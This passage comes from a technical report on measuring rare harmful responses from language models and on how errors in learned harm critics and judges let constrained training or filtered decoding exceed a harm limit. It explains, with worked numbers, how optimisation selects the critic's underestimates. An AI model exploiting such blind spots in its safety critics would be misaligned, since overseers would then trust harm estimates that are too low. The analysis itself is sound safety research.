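| Failure rate with 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |
| Hidden failures: share of prompts with none in 5 that failed in the 150 | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| The same share among the tenth that the critic ranked riskiest | 40.8% | 7.1% |

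The short test measured the overall failure rate almost exactly, but missed about half of the prompts that could make Qwen fail and more than two thirds of those that could make Gemma fail. The highest-scoring tenth of apparently safe prompts contained 2.54 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth for Qwen and 1.87 times as many for Gemma, but this was only 25% of all hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma.

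The critic had only a small advantage over simpler methods. Ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed gave a 2.40-fold improvement for Qwen and a 1.68-fold improvement for Gemma. Much of what the critic learned may therefore be that similar requests carry similar risks. Broadwater and Broadwater did not calibrate the critic's scores as probabilities, so the scores can only rank prompts, and their average would not be a usable harm rate.

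The reference also uses only 150 responses per prompt. A prompt with a query risk of one in 1,000 has only a 14% chance of producing a failure in that many responses, so the experiment cannot show whether the critic recognizes risks of one in 10,000 or less. Training would also be harder at those rates. If every prompt had a risk of one in 10,000, five responses to each of the 5,694 prompts would contain about three failures in total.

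Errors by the judge matter more as the number of responses grows. The judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses, and the human accepted 19% of the responses that the judge called failures. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 3,900 at random, that would be enough to produce Gemma's entire 3.8% of hidden failures. Random errors could not explain why the critic predicts these failures better than chance. But if the judge misreads certain topics, the critic could learn those errors, and the 150-response check would count them as successes because it uses the same judge.

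## How a cost critic's error becomes a breach of the limit in training

A developer can also use a harm estimate in training. Constrained training tries to make a model as useful as possible while keeping its expected harm below a limit. If a critic underestimates harm during testing, the report is wrong but the model stays the same. During training, the same error leads the optimizer to change the model until the underestimate reaches the limit, which puts the true harm rate above it.

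### Where the critic enters an update

Write $U(\pi)$ for the average usefulness of the policy's responses, $R(\pi)$ for its harm rate and $d$ for the harm limit. The trainer wants to solve

$$\max_\pi\; U(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\pi)\le d .$$

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) studies the general form of this problem, in which the cost can be anything that accumulates over steps. One of its examples is a wireless sensor that has to send as many readings as it can while keeping its average power use under a limit. For text, the cost is the harm label of the finished response.

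The usual method replaces the limit with a price. A multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much usefulness the trainer will give up to remove one unit of cost:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; U(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(R(\pi)-d\big).$$

The trainer doesn't know $R$, so an estimate $\hat R$ takes its place. One update has four steps:

1. The current policy writes a batch of responses and a judge labels them. Off-policy training also reuses responses from earlier versions of the policy.
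2. The trainer updates two critics on these data, one for usefulness and one for harm.
3. The trainer makes a token more likely if its estimated usefulness minus $\lambda$ times its estimated probability of harm is high compared with the alternatives. The harm critic enters here for the first time.
4. The trainer changes the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat R-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The critic enters again through $\hat R$.

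Suppose the limit is 0.0001 and $\lambda$ is 500. A token adds 0.05 to expected usefulness and 0.0002 to the probability of harm. Its penalty is 0.1, which is more than the 0.05 it adds to usefulness, so the trainer should make it rarer. If the critic estimates the added harm as 0.00005, the penalty is 0.025, which is less than 0.05, and the trainer makes the token more common.

The error in step 4 also affects harmful tokens that the critic scores correctly. If the true harm rate is 0.00015 and the critic estimates 0.000075, the multiplier falls when it should rise, which weakens the penalty on every harmful token.

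*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward critic, which estimates usefulness, can be far off and still help, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. A cost critic's estimates, however, have to be accurate in absolute terms, because step 4 compares them with a fixed number.

### What a fixed bias does

Suppose the critic reports $b$ times the true harm rate for every policy. The objective becomes

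$$U(\pi)-\lambda\big(bR(\pi)-d\big) \;=\; U(\pi)-\lambda b\Big(R(\pi)-\frac{d}{b}\Big),$$

which is the correct objective for a limit of $d/b$. Training that converges with this critic therefore gives the same model as training with a perfect critic and the wrong limit. If the critic reports half the true rate, the true rate settles at twice the limit. The multiplier cannot fix this, because it stops rising once the estimated rate meets the limit. The bias is harmless only if the most useful model would stay below the limit anyway.

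A constant error matters most when the limit is low. If the critic's estimate is always 0.0005 too low, a limit of 0.0001 allows up to 0.0006, six times what the developer intended.

Overestimation makes the model less useful instead. If the critic's estimate is twice the true rate, training holds the model to half the limit. At the best solution, $\lambda$ is the usefulness that the model would gain per unit of extra permitted harm. With $\lambda = 500$ and a limit of 0.0001, halving the permitted harm lowers usefulness by at least $500\times0.00005 = 0.025$, and usually by more, because each further reduction in harm tends to lower usefulness more than the last. If the critic's estimate is too high by more than the limit, no model can bring the estimate within the limit. The multiplier then rises without end, and usefulness stops mattering in training.

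A trainer who suspects that the critic underestimates cost can aim below the limit. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, when the number of states is finite, this can keep the total cost over the run within the limit. Their safety margin shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$ after $t$ steps. However, the margin must be smaller than the limit, because a harm rate can't be negative. Even with a proportionality constant of 1, the margin takes about two billion steps to fall below 0.0001.

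Real critics are also wrong by different amounts on different harms. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 2 of every 10,000 responses and helps with fraud equally often, but the critic detects only the fraud. Training reduces fraud to the limit of 1 in 10,000 and leaves the medical advice at 2 in 10,000, so the true rate of harm is three times the limit. If the dangerous advice also scores well on usefulness, training makes it more common without changing the critic's estimate.

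### Training selects the critic's underestimates

Even a critic with no average bias will underestimate the cost of the actions that training favours. Suppose ten actions have the same true cost, and the critic's errors for them are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The lowest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is $-1.54$ on average, so a policy that always takes the action with the lowest estimated cost takes one whose cost the critic underestimates by about $1.5\sigma$ on average. The average underestimate is $0.56\sigma$ with two actions and $2.5\sigma$ with a hundred.

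If each action has a true harm probability of 0.0001 and $\sigma$ is half of that, the critic's estimate for the chosen action averages 0.000023. When the errors grow and shrink with the true rate, this is the same as a fixed bias of $b = 0.23$, and the harm rate settles at 4.3 times the limit. (Normal errors are only an approximation here, because a probability can't be negative.)

Training also rewards usefulness, so it does not always choose the action with the lowest estimated cost, and this usually makes the underestimate smaller. The underestimate is largest when the multiplier is large, which is when training gives the most weight to reducing harm. Temporal-difference learning then carries the underestimate back to predictions at earlier steps. Wu and colleagues expect larger errors in off-policy training, where the stored data come from policies that behaved differently.

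### Why rare harm makes this worse

When costs are common, training tends to correct an underestimate. The policy moves towards actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe, those actions incur costs, and the new data raise the estimate. If the true cost rate is one in ten, a few dozen responses are enough. If it is 3 in 10,000, the first harmful response comes after about 3,300 responses on average, and every label before it supports the low estimate.

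The trainer could set the multiplier by counting harms in fresh responses and use the critic only in step 3. This would keep the critic's bias out of the multiplier, but the count would be very noisy. With a limit of 0.0001, a batch of 512 responses contains no harm 95% of the time if the model is at the limit, and 90% of the time if it is at twice the limit. Each batch without a harm lowers the multiplier slightly, and a batch with one harm raises it by nearly 19 times that amount. Telling the two rates apart takes about 80,000 responses, which should contain 8 harms at the limit and 16 at twice the limit. Collecting that many responses takes 156 batches, and the policy changes after each one.

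### Evidence from simulated control

Almost all the experiments on this problem use simulated robots, vehicles or buildings, not language models, and their costs are usually far more common than one in 10,000.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trace breaches of the limit to underestimated costs. They trained agents with two standard methods, one that uses a multiplier and one that enforces the limit directly at each update. During training, they compared the critic's estimates with the average cost of 1,000 fresh episodes. With both methods, the estimates were consistently too low in every environment shown.

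Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an artificial cost near places where the agent has already been unsafe:

1. The method stores the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited, in a compressed form that roughly preserves the distances between them.
2. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states. The closer they are, the larger the artificial cost.
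3. The critic learns to predict the real cost plus $\beta$ times the artificial cost.
4. The method compares the critic's estimates with costs from sampled episodes. It raises $\beta$ if the critic is too low and lowers it if the critic is too high. A decay factor also shrinks the artificial cost over time.

MICE was tested on eight tasks with six random seeds each. In four tasks a simple robot or car had to reach goals or drive in circles without entering forbidden areas, and in the other four a simulated body had to run without exceeding a speed limit. The limit was a total cost of 25 in an episode of up to 1,000 steps, and each run lasted ten million steps. MICE greatly reduced breaches in the navigation tasks and had none in the running tasks, with rewards similar to or better than those of the other methods. Its critic's bias also moved close to zero.

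These results do not fully isolate the effect of the bias, because the artificial cost steers the agent away from danger as well as raising the critic's estimates. When Gao and colleagues replaced the artificial cost with a constant, rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more breaches than a constant of 3. Raising every estimate by the same amount is therefore not enough, and the correction has to be larger in dangerous situations.

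A cost of 25 in 1,000 steps means that the agent may be unsafe 2.5% of the time, so the memory fills quickly. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, the memory would be nearly empty. Step 4 would also tend to fail, because most samples of a few hundred episodes would contain no harm. The critic's estimate would then appear too high, and the method would reduce $\beta$ just when the critic needed correcting.

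Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, give more direct evidence about the effect of rare costs. In their navigation tasks, where costs are sparse, the critics underestimated cost early in training and the agents exceeded the limit. Changing how the agents explored made little difference, and they conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

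### Ensembles of critics

One remedy is to train several cost critics and add a margin where they disagree. Wu and colleagues use

$$\hat C_{\text{upper}} \;=\; \text{mean of the critics} \;+\; k\times\text{their standard deviation}.$$

Without the margin ($k=0$), the agents never settled within the limit on two of the navigation tasks. Larger values of $k$ generally reduced cost, but too large a value also limited reward. The method also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the estimated excess, which makes the policy and the multiplier oscillate less. That penalty relies on the same critics, so it does not remove their bias.

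A simpler version trains two critics and uses the higher estimate. In the example with ten equally costly actions, this would reduce the average gap from $1.5\sigma$ to about $0.7\sigma$ if all the errors were independent. Gao and colleagues found that it reduced the underestimation on two tasks but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two networks.

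Correlated errors among the critics are a serious weakness when harms are rare. Wu and colleagues' critics differ only in their starting weights and learn from the same data. If the data contain no example of some harm, all the critics can estimate its probability as near zero, and the margin disappears. On a task with sparse costs, even their upper estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training.

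Wu and colleagues also ran one test outside simulation, on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. The policy set bids to maximise payments while meeting each advertiser's target return, and could change only once a week. In the fourth week their method brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method. It also had the lowest violation rate, but that was still 17%.

### Conservative critics

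A trainer can also make a single critic pessimistic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the critic's loss that raises its cost estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. This makes the critic most pessimistic about behaviour it has not seen. The critic learns only from whether the agent failed, so this setting is closer than most to training on harm labels.

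They prove that, with high probability, each update keeps the probability of failure below

$$d+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate per step. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later costs, $\kappa$ limits how far one update can move the policy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change in cost from following the new policy for one step.

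At $\gamma=0.99$, an average overestimate of 0.0001 per step lowers the bound by 0.01, and an underestimate of the same size raises it by 0.01. A shift of 0.01 is a third of the 3% failure limit in their main experiments but a hundred times a limit of 0.0001. The last term weakens the guarantee further. Gao and colleagues prove a bound with the same term, and at their settings it equals $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Keeping it below 0.0001 would require an $\epsilon$ below one in 14 million.

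On simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. Reward grew more slowly under stricter limits. Failures continued even with a limit of zero, mostly early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. At each step, the agent samples up to 100 possible actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Choosing the lowest estimate produces the selection effect, so some of the critic's pessimism only offsets that bias.

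Pessimism can also make an agent almost useless, especially when it learns from a fixed dataset and can't test its estimates. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on four running tasks, with reward scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest in the data. A pessimistic method called CPQ stayed within the cost limit on a walking robot but scored only 0.08. On another robot it scored 0.71, but its cost was almost 15 times the limit, so pessimism did not guarantee safety. A multiplier method without a pessimistic cost critic scored 1.06 on that second robot, with a cost 64 times the limit.

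Guo and colleagues' method met the limit on all four tasks, with scores from 0.68 to 0.88. It combines an ensemble margin with a penalty for departing from the behaviour in the data, but the comparison does not show how much each part contributes.

### Limits on the worst cases

A trainer can limit the average cost of the worst episodes, called the conditional value at risk, instead of the average cost of all episodes. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of limit in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Each result in the table is an average over ten training runs.

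| Task | Limit | The limit applies to | Reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 10 | All episodes | 35.1 | 15.5 |
| | | Worst half | 33.8 | 5.0 |
| | | Worst quarter | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| Press buttons | 10 | All episodes | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| | | Worst half | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| | | Worst quarter | 10.1 | 4.7 |
| Manage a building's energy | 720 | All episodes | −606 | 773 |
| | | Worst 5% | −1,418 | 623 |

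The agents trained to limit average cost exceeded the limit on all three tasks. On the button task they ended at almost twice the limit, as they would if the critic estimated half the true cost, but McCarthy and colleagues did not measure the critic's bias. Limiting the average cost of the worst half of outcomes brought overall average cost well below 10 with little loss of reward. Limiting that of the worst quarter reduced reward on the button task by almost a third.

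Risk-averse agents can also fail to learn the task. In a small maze, the short route usually costs 2 but costs 20 when a guard is present, while the long route always costs 4. The limit is 5 and applies to the worst 5% of episodes, so only the long route is acceptable. With a 10% chance of a guard, the risk-averse agent learned the long route in only 3 of 10 runs. McCarthy and colleagues believe the agent overestimated the cost of that route and so explored it too little. Their method explores as if uncertain costs were low, and succeeded in 8 of 10 runs.

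For a yes-or-no harm, limiting the average cost of the worst cases has the same effect as setting a stricter limit on the harm rate. If harm has probability $p$ and we average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses, with $\alpha > p$, that fraction contains all the harm and its average cost is $p/\alpha$. A limit of 0.002 on the worst 5% is therefore the same as a limit of 0.0001 on the harm rate. Limiting the worst cases is useful when some harms are much worse than others.

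### The strictest limit among these tests

Li and colleagues' driving test comes closest to setting a limit on rare harm. A crash, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation has a cost of 10, and the cost limit is 0.01, which allows about one such event in 1,000 drives if we ignore discounting. They chose a limit near zero to keep the constraint active throughout training, so the agents were not expected to meet it. Their cost critic is an ensemble that predicts the whole distribution of future cost and discards the lowest predictions.

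The limit would allow about 2 events in 2,000 test drives per scenario. Li and colleagues' agent had 14 at a junction without traffic lights, 21 at a T-junction and 103 when overtaking. Overtaking was especially hard because the simulated cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so small differences between methods mean little.

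Caution can make an agent less useful without making it safer. When overtaking, an agent that used McCarthy and colleagues' exploration method ran out of time on 887 of the 2,000 drives and crashed 97 times. Li and colleagues' agent never ran out of time and crashed 99 times.

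## Language models trained or decoded under learned harm estimates

In most of the simulated tasks of the previous section, the costs from the simulator were correct, and only predictions of future cost could be wrong. For a language model, a learned cost model estimates even the cost of a finished response.

### The average-cost limit in Safe RLHF

Most later work modifies Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a method by Dai and colleagues. Crowdworkers label a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compare two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learns from the harmfulness comparisons and the safety labels.

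Write $c(y)$ for the cost of a response and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If annotators find $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$, the cost model's loss on that pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_1)-c(y_2)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_1c(y_1)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_2c(y_2)\big),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The comparison term depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore give the scores no fixed zero. The label terms supply one by pushing harmful responses above zero and safe ones below.

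Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that for all possible responses, so they limited the average cost instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reports that later methods make the same substitution for the same reason.

The average score is a poor measure of rare harm. Suppose safe responses score −10 and harmful ones +20. A limit of zero on the average then allows a third of all responses to be harmful. Allowing only one in 10,000 would require a limit of −9.997, which is just 0.027 below the average at a harm rate of one in 1,000. If training made refusals slightly more cautious and lowered the typical safe score to −10.03, the harm rate could rise from 1 to 11 in 10,000 with no change in the average.

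Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. In each round they collected new labels on the current model's responses and retrained the reward and cost models, which helps keep the cost model up to date. From the second round on, they also added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous version. Human evaluators found the final model much more helpful and less harmful than Alpaca-7B.

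The plots comparing the models' estimated harm use only the most probable response to each prompt. This hides rare harm, as Angell and colleagues showed by repeatedly sampling Llama-3.1-8B.

Some studies also evaluate the trained model with the same cost model they used to train it. *BeaverTails* (2023) does this when it reports lower costs after Safe RLHF training, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses one published cost model for both training and evaluation. A lower score then shows that the optimizer worked, but it can't reveal harms that the cost model misses.

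### A confidence test on the average cost

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF and call the result HC-RLHF. During training, the average cost plus a safety margin must stay within the cost limit. After training, the model answers held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the responses. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost exceeds the cost limit, the method returns no model.

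The method provably returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$, a value chosen by whoever runs the method. The proof assumes that the average test score is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It also takes the learned cost model as the definition of harm.

The test is too coarse for rare harm. With 4,000 test responses, as in one of the experiments, and scores with a standard deviation of 5, the upper limit for $\delta = 10\%$ is about 0.1 above the sample average. That margin is nearly four times the 0.027 difference in average score between harm rates of one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The same held-out design would be more useful with yes-or-no labels from an independent judge. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate would be 0.075% after 4,000 responses without harm, and 0.01% after 30,000.

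HC-RLHF's cost model also leaves out the label terms, so the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, but an average of −3, which passes a limit of zero, would become +2, which fails.

In 30 runs of HC-RLHF at $\delta = 10\%$, no returned model exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, that would put the failure probability below about 10%, just enough to support the claim, but they were not independent because they resampled the same data. The contrast with Safe RLHF was clearer in single runs at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. All of these tests used the cost model from training to score the results.

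In a more independent check on 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. This suggests some improvement, but comparisons between two models don't give a harm rate for either.

### A cost model trained on absolute labels

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) fine-tune Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, instead of on comparisons. The fine-tuned model estimates the probability that a response is harmful, so the average of its outputs is a plug-in estimate of the harm rate.

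They argue that comparisons can push a safe response's score above zero, because $k$ responses give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. This count does not match the loss above, in which every comparison includes the labels of both responses. If the highest-scoring safe response has a score of zero or more, each comparison with another safe response contributes at most 1/2 to the gradient toward raising that score, while its accompanying label contributes at least 1/2 toward lowering it. The score therefore settles below zero if the model can score each response freely and annotators never rank a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one.

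Real networks give similar scores to similar texts, so they can still score some texts wrongly. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model flagged a response that advised calling a locksmith, apparently because the response mentioned picking a lock.

Their training objective replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; U(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x,y)]-d\big).$$

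They prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the penalty $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.0001 requires a penalty of at least 100,000. If rewards can be as low as −10, the required penalty seems to double. In practice they use a moderate penalty chosen by experiment. The theorem also applies only to the exact optimum and to the average cost estimated by the learned model.

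Other proofs have a similar gap. Du and colleagues point out that one earlier guarantee assumes the best policy under the learned cost model also meets the real limit, which is hard to verify.

Unlike most of these studies, this one has human verdicts on individual responses. On 1,000 random test prompts, the new cost model passed 898 responses from the model trained against its score, and human experts judged 56 of those (6.2%) unsafe. The true harm rate across all 1,000 prompts was therefore at least 5.6%. The cost model also passed 786 of the Safe RLHF model's responses, of which 72 (9.2%) were unsafe. Since this share was higher than the trained model's, there is no sign here that training taught the model to produce unsafe responses that the cost model misses.

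On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, the new model gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, but the cost model used in training judged which responses were safe. When people compared responses to 1,172 prompts, they preferred the new model to Safe RLHF on harmlessness 59.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

### Limits on the whole cost distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, try to control the tail of the cost distribution as well as its average. Their method, RAD, compares the trained model with the reference model from which training started. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of the trained model's responses do not exceed, and define $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ in the same way for the reference model. RAD requires

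$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa .$$

The integral adds up the improvements and leaves out any part of the distribution where the new model is worse. Suppose 99% of the reference model's responses have a cost of 0 and the rest have a cost of 10. If one in 1,000 of the new model's responses has a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of −12, the integral is about 12. The new model then meets the experiments' requirement of $\kappa = 10$, although its worst responses have ten times the cost of the reference model's worst.

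A weight inside the integral can emphasize the highest costs. Chittepu and colleagues prove that meeting the weighted requirement lowers the correspondingly weighted average cost by at least $\kappa$, but only if the new model is no worse than the reference at any weighted point of the distribution. They say that training typically approaches this condition but does not enforce it. The method also estimates the distribution from sampled responses, so weighting cannot account for severe harms that are missing from a batch.

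The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds per method. The table shows the share of responses that the cost model used in training classified as safe. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged RAD's response less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests.

| Weighting | Safe, by training cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
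|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| A single high-cost point | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Only the highest costs | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Wang (steeply rising) | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

Safe RLHF scored 93% on the training cost model. The version with the lowest safe share, 88%, still did better than Safe RLHF under the independent judge, while the Wang version lost its advantage. The two tests use different prompts as well as different judges, and many of the HarmBench figures vary by 5 to 10 points between seeds, so the exact order means little. But the training score clearly predicted results on the other test poorly.

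The reference model's responses had an average cost close to zero, and the cost model classified 55% of them as safe. Because the cost model was trained only on comparisons, "safe" may mean little more than "less harmful than the reference model's typical response".

### Filtering tokens with a critic

A critic can also reduce harm during decoding, without changing the model. Einbinder and colleagues' filter uses a critic $V$ that predicts the probability that the text will finish safely. The filter samples up to $K$ candidates for the next token from the model and takes the first with $V$ of at least a threshold $\tau$. If none reaches $\tau$, it takes the candidate with the highest $V$.

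In the earlier phishing example, the opening "Sure" had a harm probability of 0.2, so $V = 0.8$. If the next word was "here", $V$ fell to 0.26, and any other word raised it to 0.98. A filter with $\tau = 0.5$ would accept "Sure", reject "here" and draw again.

With an exact critic and enough candidates, this filter would remove all harm from any prompt whose probability of a safe response is at least $\tau$. Each value is the average of the possible next values, so at least one next token always passes the filter. After the last token the value is 0 or 1, so a token that completes a harmful response always fails. Any harm that remains on such prompts must therefore come from critic error or too few candidates. Einbinder and colleagues state a weaker result, that the probability of a safe finish never drops below $\tau$.

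#### The bound on needless interventions

Filtering can also disrupt a response that would have ended safely. Einbinder and colleagues bound how often this happens. Among responses that end safely, the odds of harm, $(1-V)/V$, stay the same on average from one token to the next. By a result called Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property that starts at $m$ ever reaches $a$ with probability at most $m/a$. The odds start at $Q/(1-Q)$, where $Q$ is the query risk, and the filter intervenes only when they exceed $(1-\tau)/\tau$. For a single prompt, this gives

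$$\Pr\big(V \text{ falls below } \tau \,\big|\, \text{safe ending}\big) \;\le\; \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\cdot\frac{Q}{1-Q}.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the filter would disrupt at most about one safe response in 10,000 when the query risk is one in 10,000, and at most 11% of safe responses when the query risk is 10%.

The proof fails for a learned critic because its errors can push the estimated odds up at any token. Suppose the true value stays at 0.95 for 300 tokens before a safe ending, the threshold is 0.7, and the critic makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate then has a 0.6% chance of falling below the threshold at any one token, but an 85% chance of doing so at least once during the response. For an exact critic, the proof would bound that second probability at 12%.

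Calibrating the threshold on held-out data restores the bound. The developer collects fresh responses that a judge has labelled safe, records the critic's lowest value on each, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share $\alpha$ of them fall below it, with a small correction for sample size. This does not assume that the critic is accurate, but new prompts must come from the same distribution as those used for calibration. In the experiments, the rate of needless interventions stayed close to the target $\alpha$.

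Calibrating a critic on safe responses does not limit how often it misses harm. A critic that gave every text a value of 1 would cause no needless interventions, but it would also block nothing. Bounding the misses in the same way would require held-out harmful responses, and at a harm rate of one in 10,000, finding each one takes about 10,000 draws.

#### Thresholds and exponential reweighting under error

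A common alternative multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda \hat V}$, where $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This makes dangerous tokens rarer without forbidding them. In the phishing example, "here" follows "Sure" 25% of the time. Reweighting with $\lambda = 2$ lowers that to 7%, and the filter lowers it to zero. If the critic overestimates the value of "here" as 0.5, the filter accepts the word and leaves its probability at 25%, while reweighting lowers it to 11%.

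Einbinder and colleagues' worst-case results show the same trade-off. If the critic's error is at most $\eta$, reweighting changes the probability of any set of next tokens by at most $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$. For $\eta = 0.1$, this bound is 0.10 when $\lambda = 2$ and 0.46 when $\lambda = 10$. The error doesn't affect which tokens the filter allows if every token's true value is more than $\eta$ from the threshold, but it can change them completely if most values are close to it.

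A robustness test added random noise to the critic's estimates, ranging from zero to twice the estimates' standard deviation. The filter produced more harmless responses than reweighting in 14 of 15 comparisons. On prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, for example, 93.5% of the filter's responses were harmless without noise and 85% to 92% were harmless with it, compared with 79.5% to 83% for reweighting.

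This is weak evidence that the filter is more robust. Reweighting ran at $\lambda = 0.2$, the weakest of the five settings in the main experiments, where it has little effect and noise can do little damage. On the PKU prompts, the filter ran at its strongest setting, which allows it to disturb 85% of safe responses. The filter was already ahead without noise, and its lead shrank as noise increased. Random noise also doesn't reproduce the more dangerous kind of error, in which the critic consistently rates a harm as safe. And because the same Llama-3.1-8B judge labelled both the critic's training data and the test results, the test can't reveal the judge's own mistakes.

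### A safety budget for every response

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) returns to the stricter aim of limiting harm in every response. Each response starts with a safety budget, and any harm in the text reduces it. The state includes the remaining budget as well as the text so far, and running out of budget brings an infinite penalty. A policy with any chance of exceeding the budget would have an infinite expected penalty, so a policy with a finite expected penalty stays within budget with probability 1.

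This proof holds for an exactly optimal policy, and only if some policy has a finite expected penalty. It also takes the cost function as given, so a harmful response that the function assigns zero cost doesn't use up any of the budget.

The practical version, InferenceGuard, replaces infinity with a large number and searches over a limited set of continuations. Where costs are available only for finished responses, a critic predicts whether an unfinished response will stay within budget. The search keeps the response as a candidate if that probability is above 0.5, so a continuation with a 49% risk passes, as does one with a risk of one in a million. The cost model then checks the finished response directly, so the critic mainly affects whether the search reaches an acceptable ending.

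The critic learns from the outcomes of five sampled responses to each training prompt rather than from temporal differences. Ji and colleagues chose outcomes partly because this lets them train the safety and usefulness predictions separately. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, the responses to the roughly 37,400 training prompts would include only about 19 harmful ones.

InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within its limit on estimated harm when it guided Alpaca-7B, so "almost sure" safety failed for about 9% of them. When it guided Beaver-v3, a safety-trained model, 100% stayed within the limit. For Beaver, 3,400 test prompts without a failure would put the rate of exceeding the limit below about 0.09%. The 91.04% and 100% figures were measured with the Safe RLHF cost model, which InferenceGuard also uses to choose its responses. Choosing among many candidates by that model's score favours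 responses whose harm it underestimates, the selection effect described in the previous section.

Another decoding method keeps Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score candidates by reward minus a multiplier times cost. They use a small set of prompts to find the multiplier at which the average cost meets the limit. Binary search works because the average cost never rises as the multiplier increases. The multiplier has an exact meaning only when the method reweights whole responses, and they call it a heuristic for token-by-token decoding.

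### Training with a better or worse critic

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a critic's quality matters by training the same model with each of two critics and comparing the results. The models it studies learn to retract their own harmful text. When such a model detects a violation, it generates a command to delete the last $x$ tokens and continues from there.

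The paper's "critic" reads text the model has already written, so it is a judge in this report's terms. It also sets the training reward: +1 for a safe response or a successful correction, −0.2 for a failed correction, −0.5 for an unnecessary deletion, and −1 for an uncorrected violation.

The stronger judge was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-made examples and the weaker one 82%. The table shows how often the trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models responded harmfully.

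| Test | Stronger judge | Weaker judge | Supervised training only |
|---|---|---|---|
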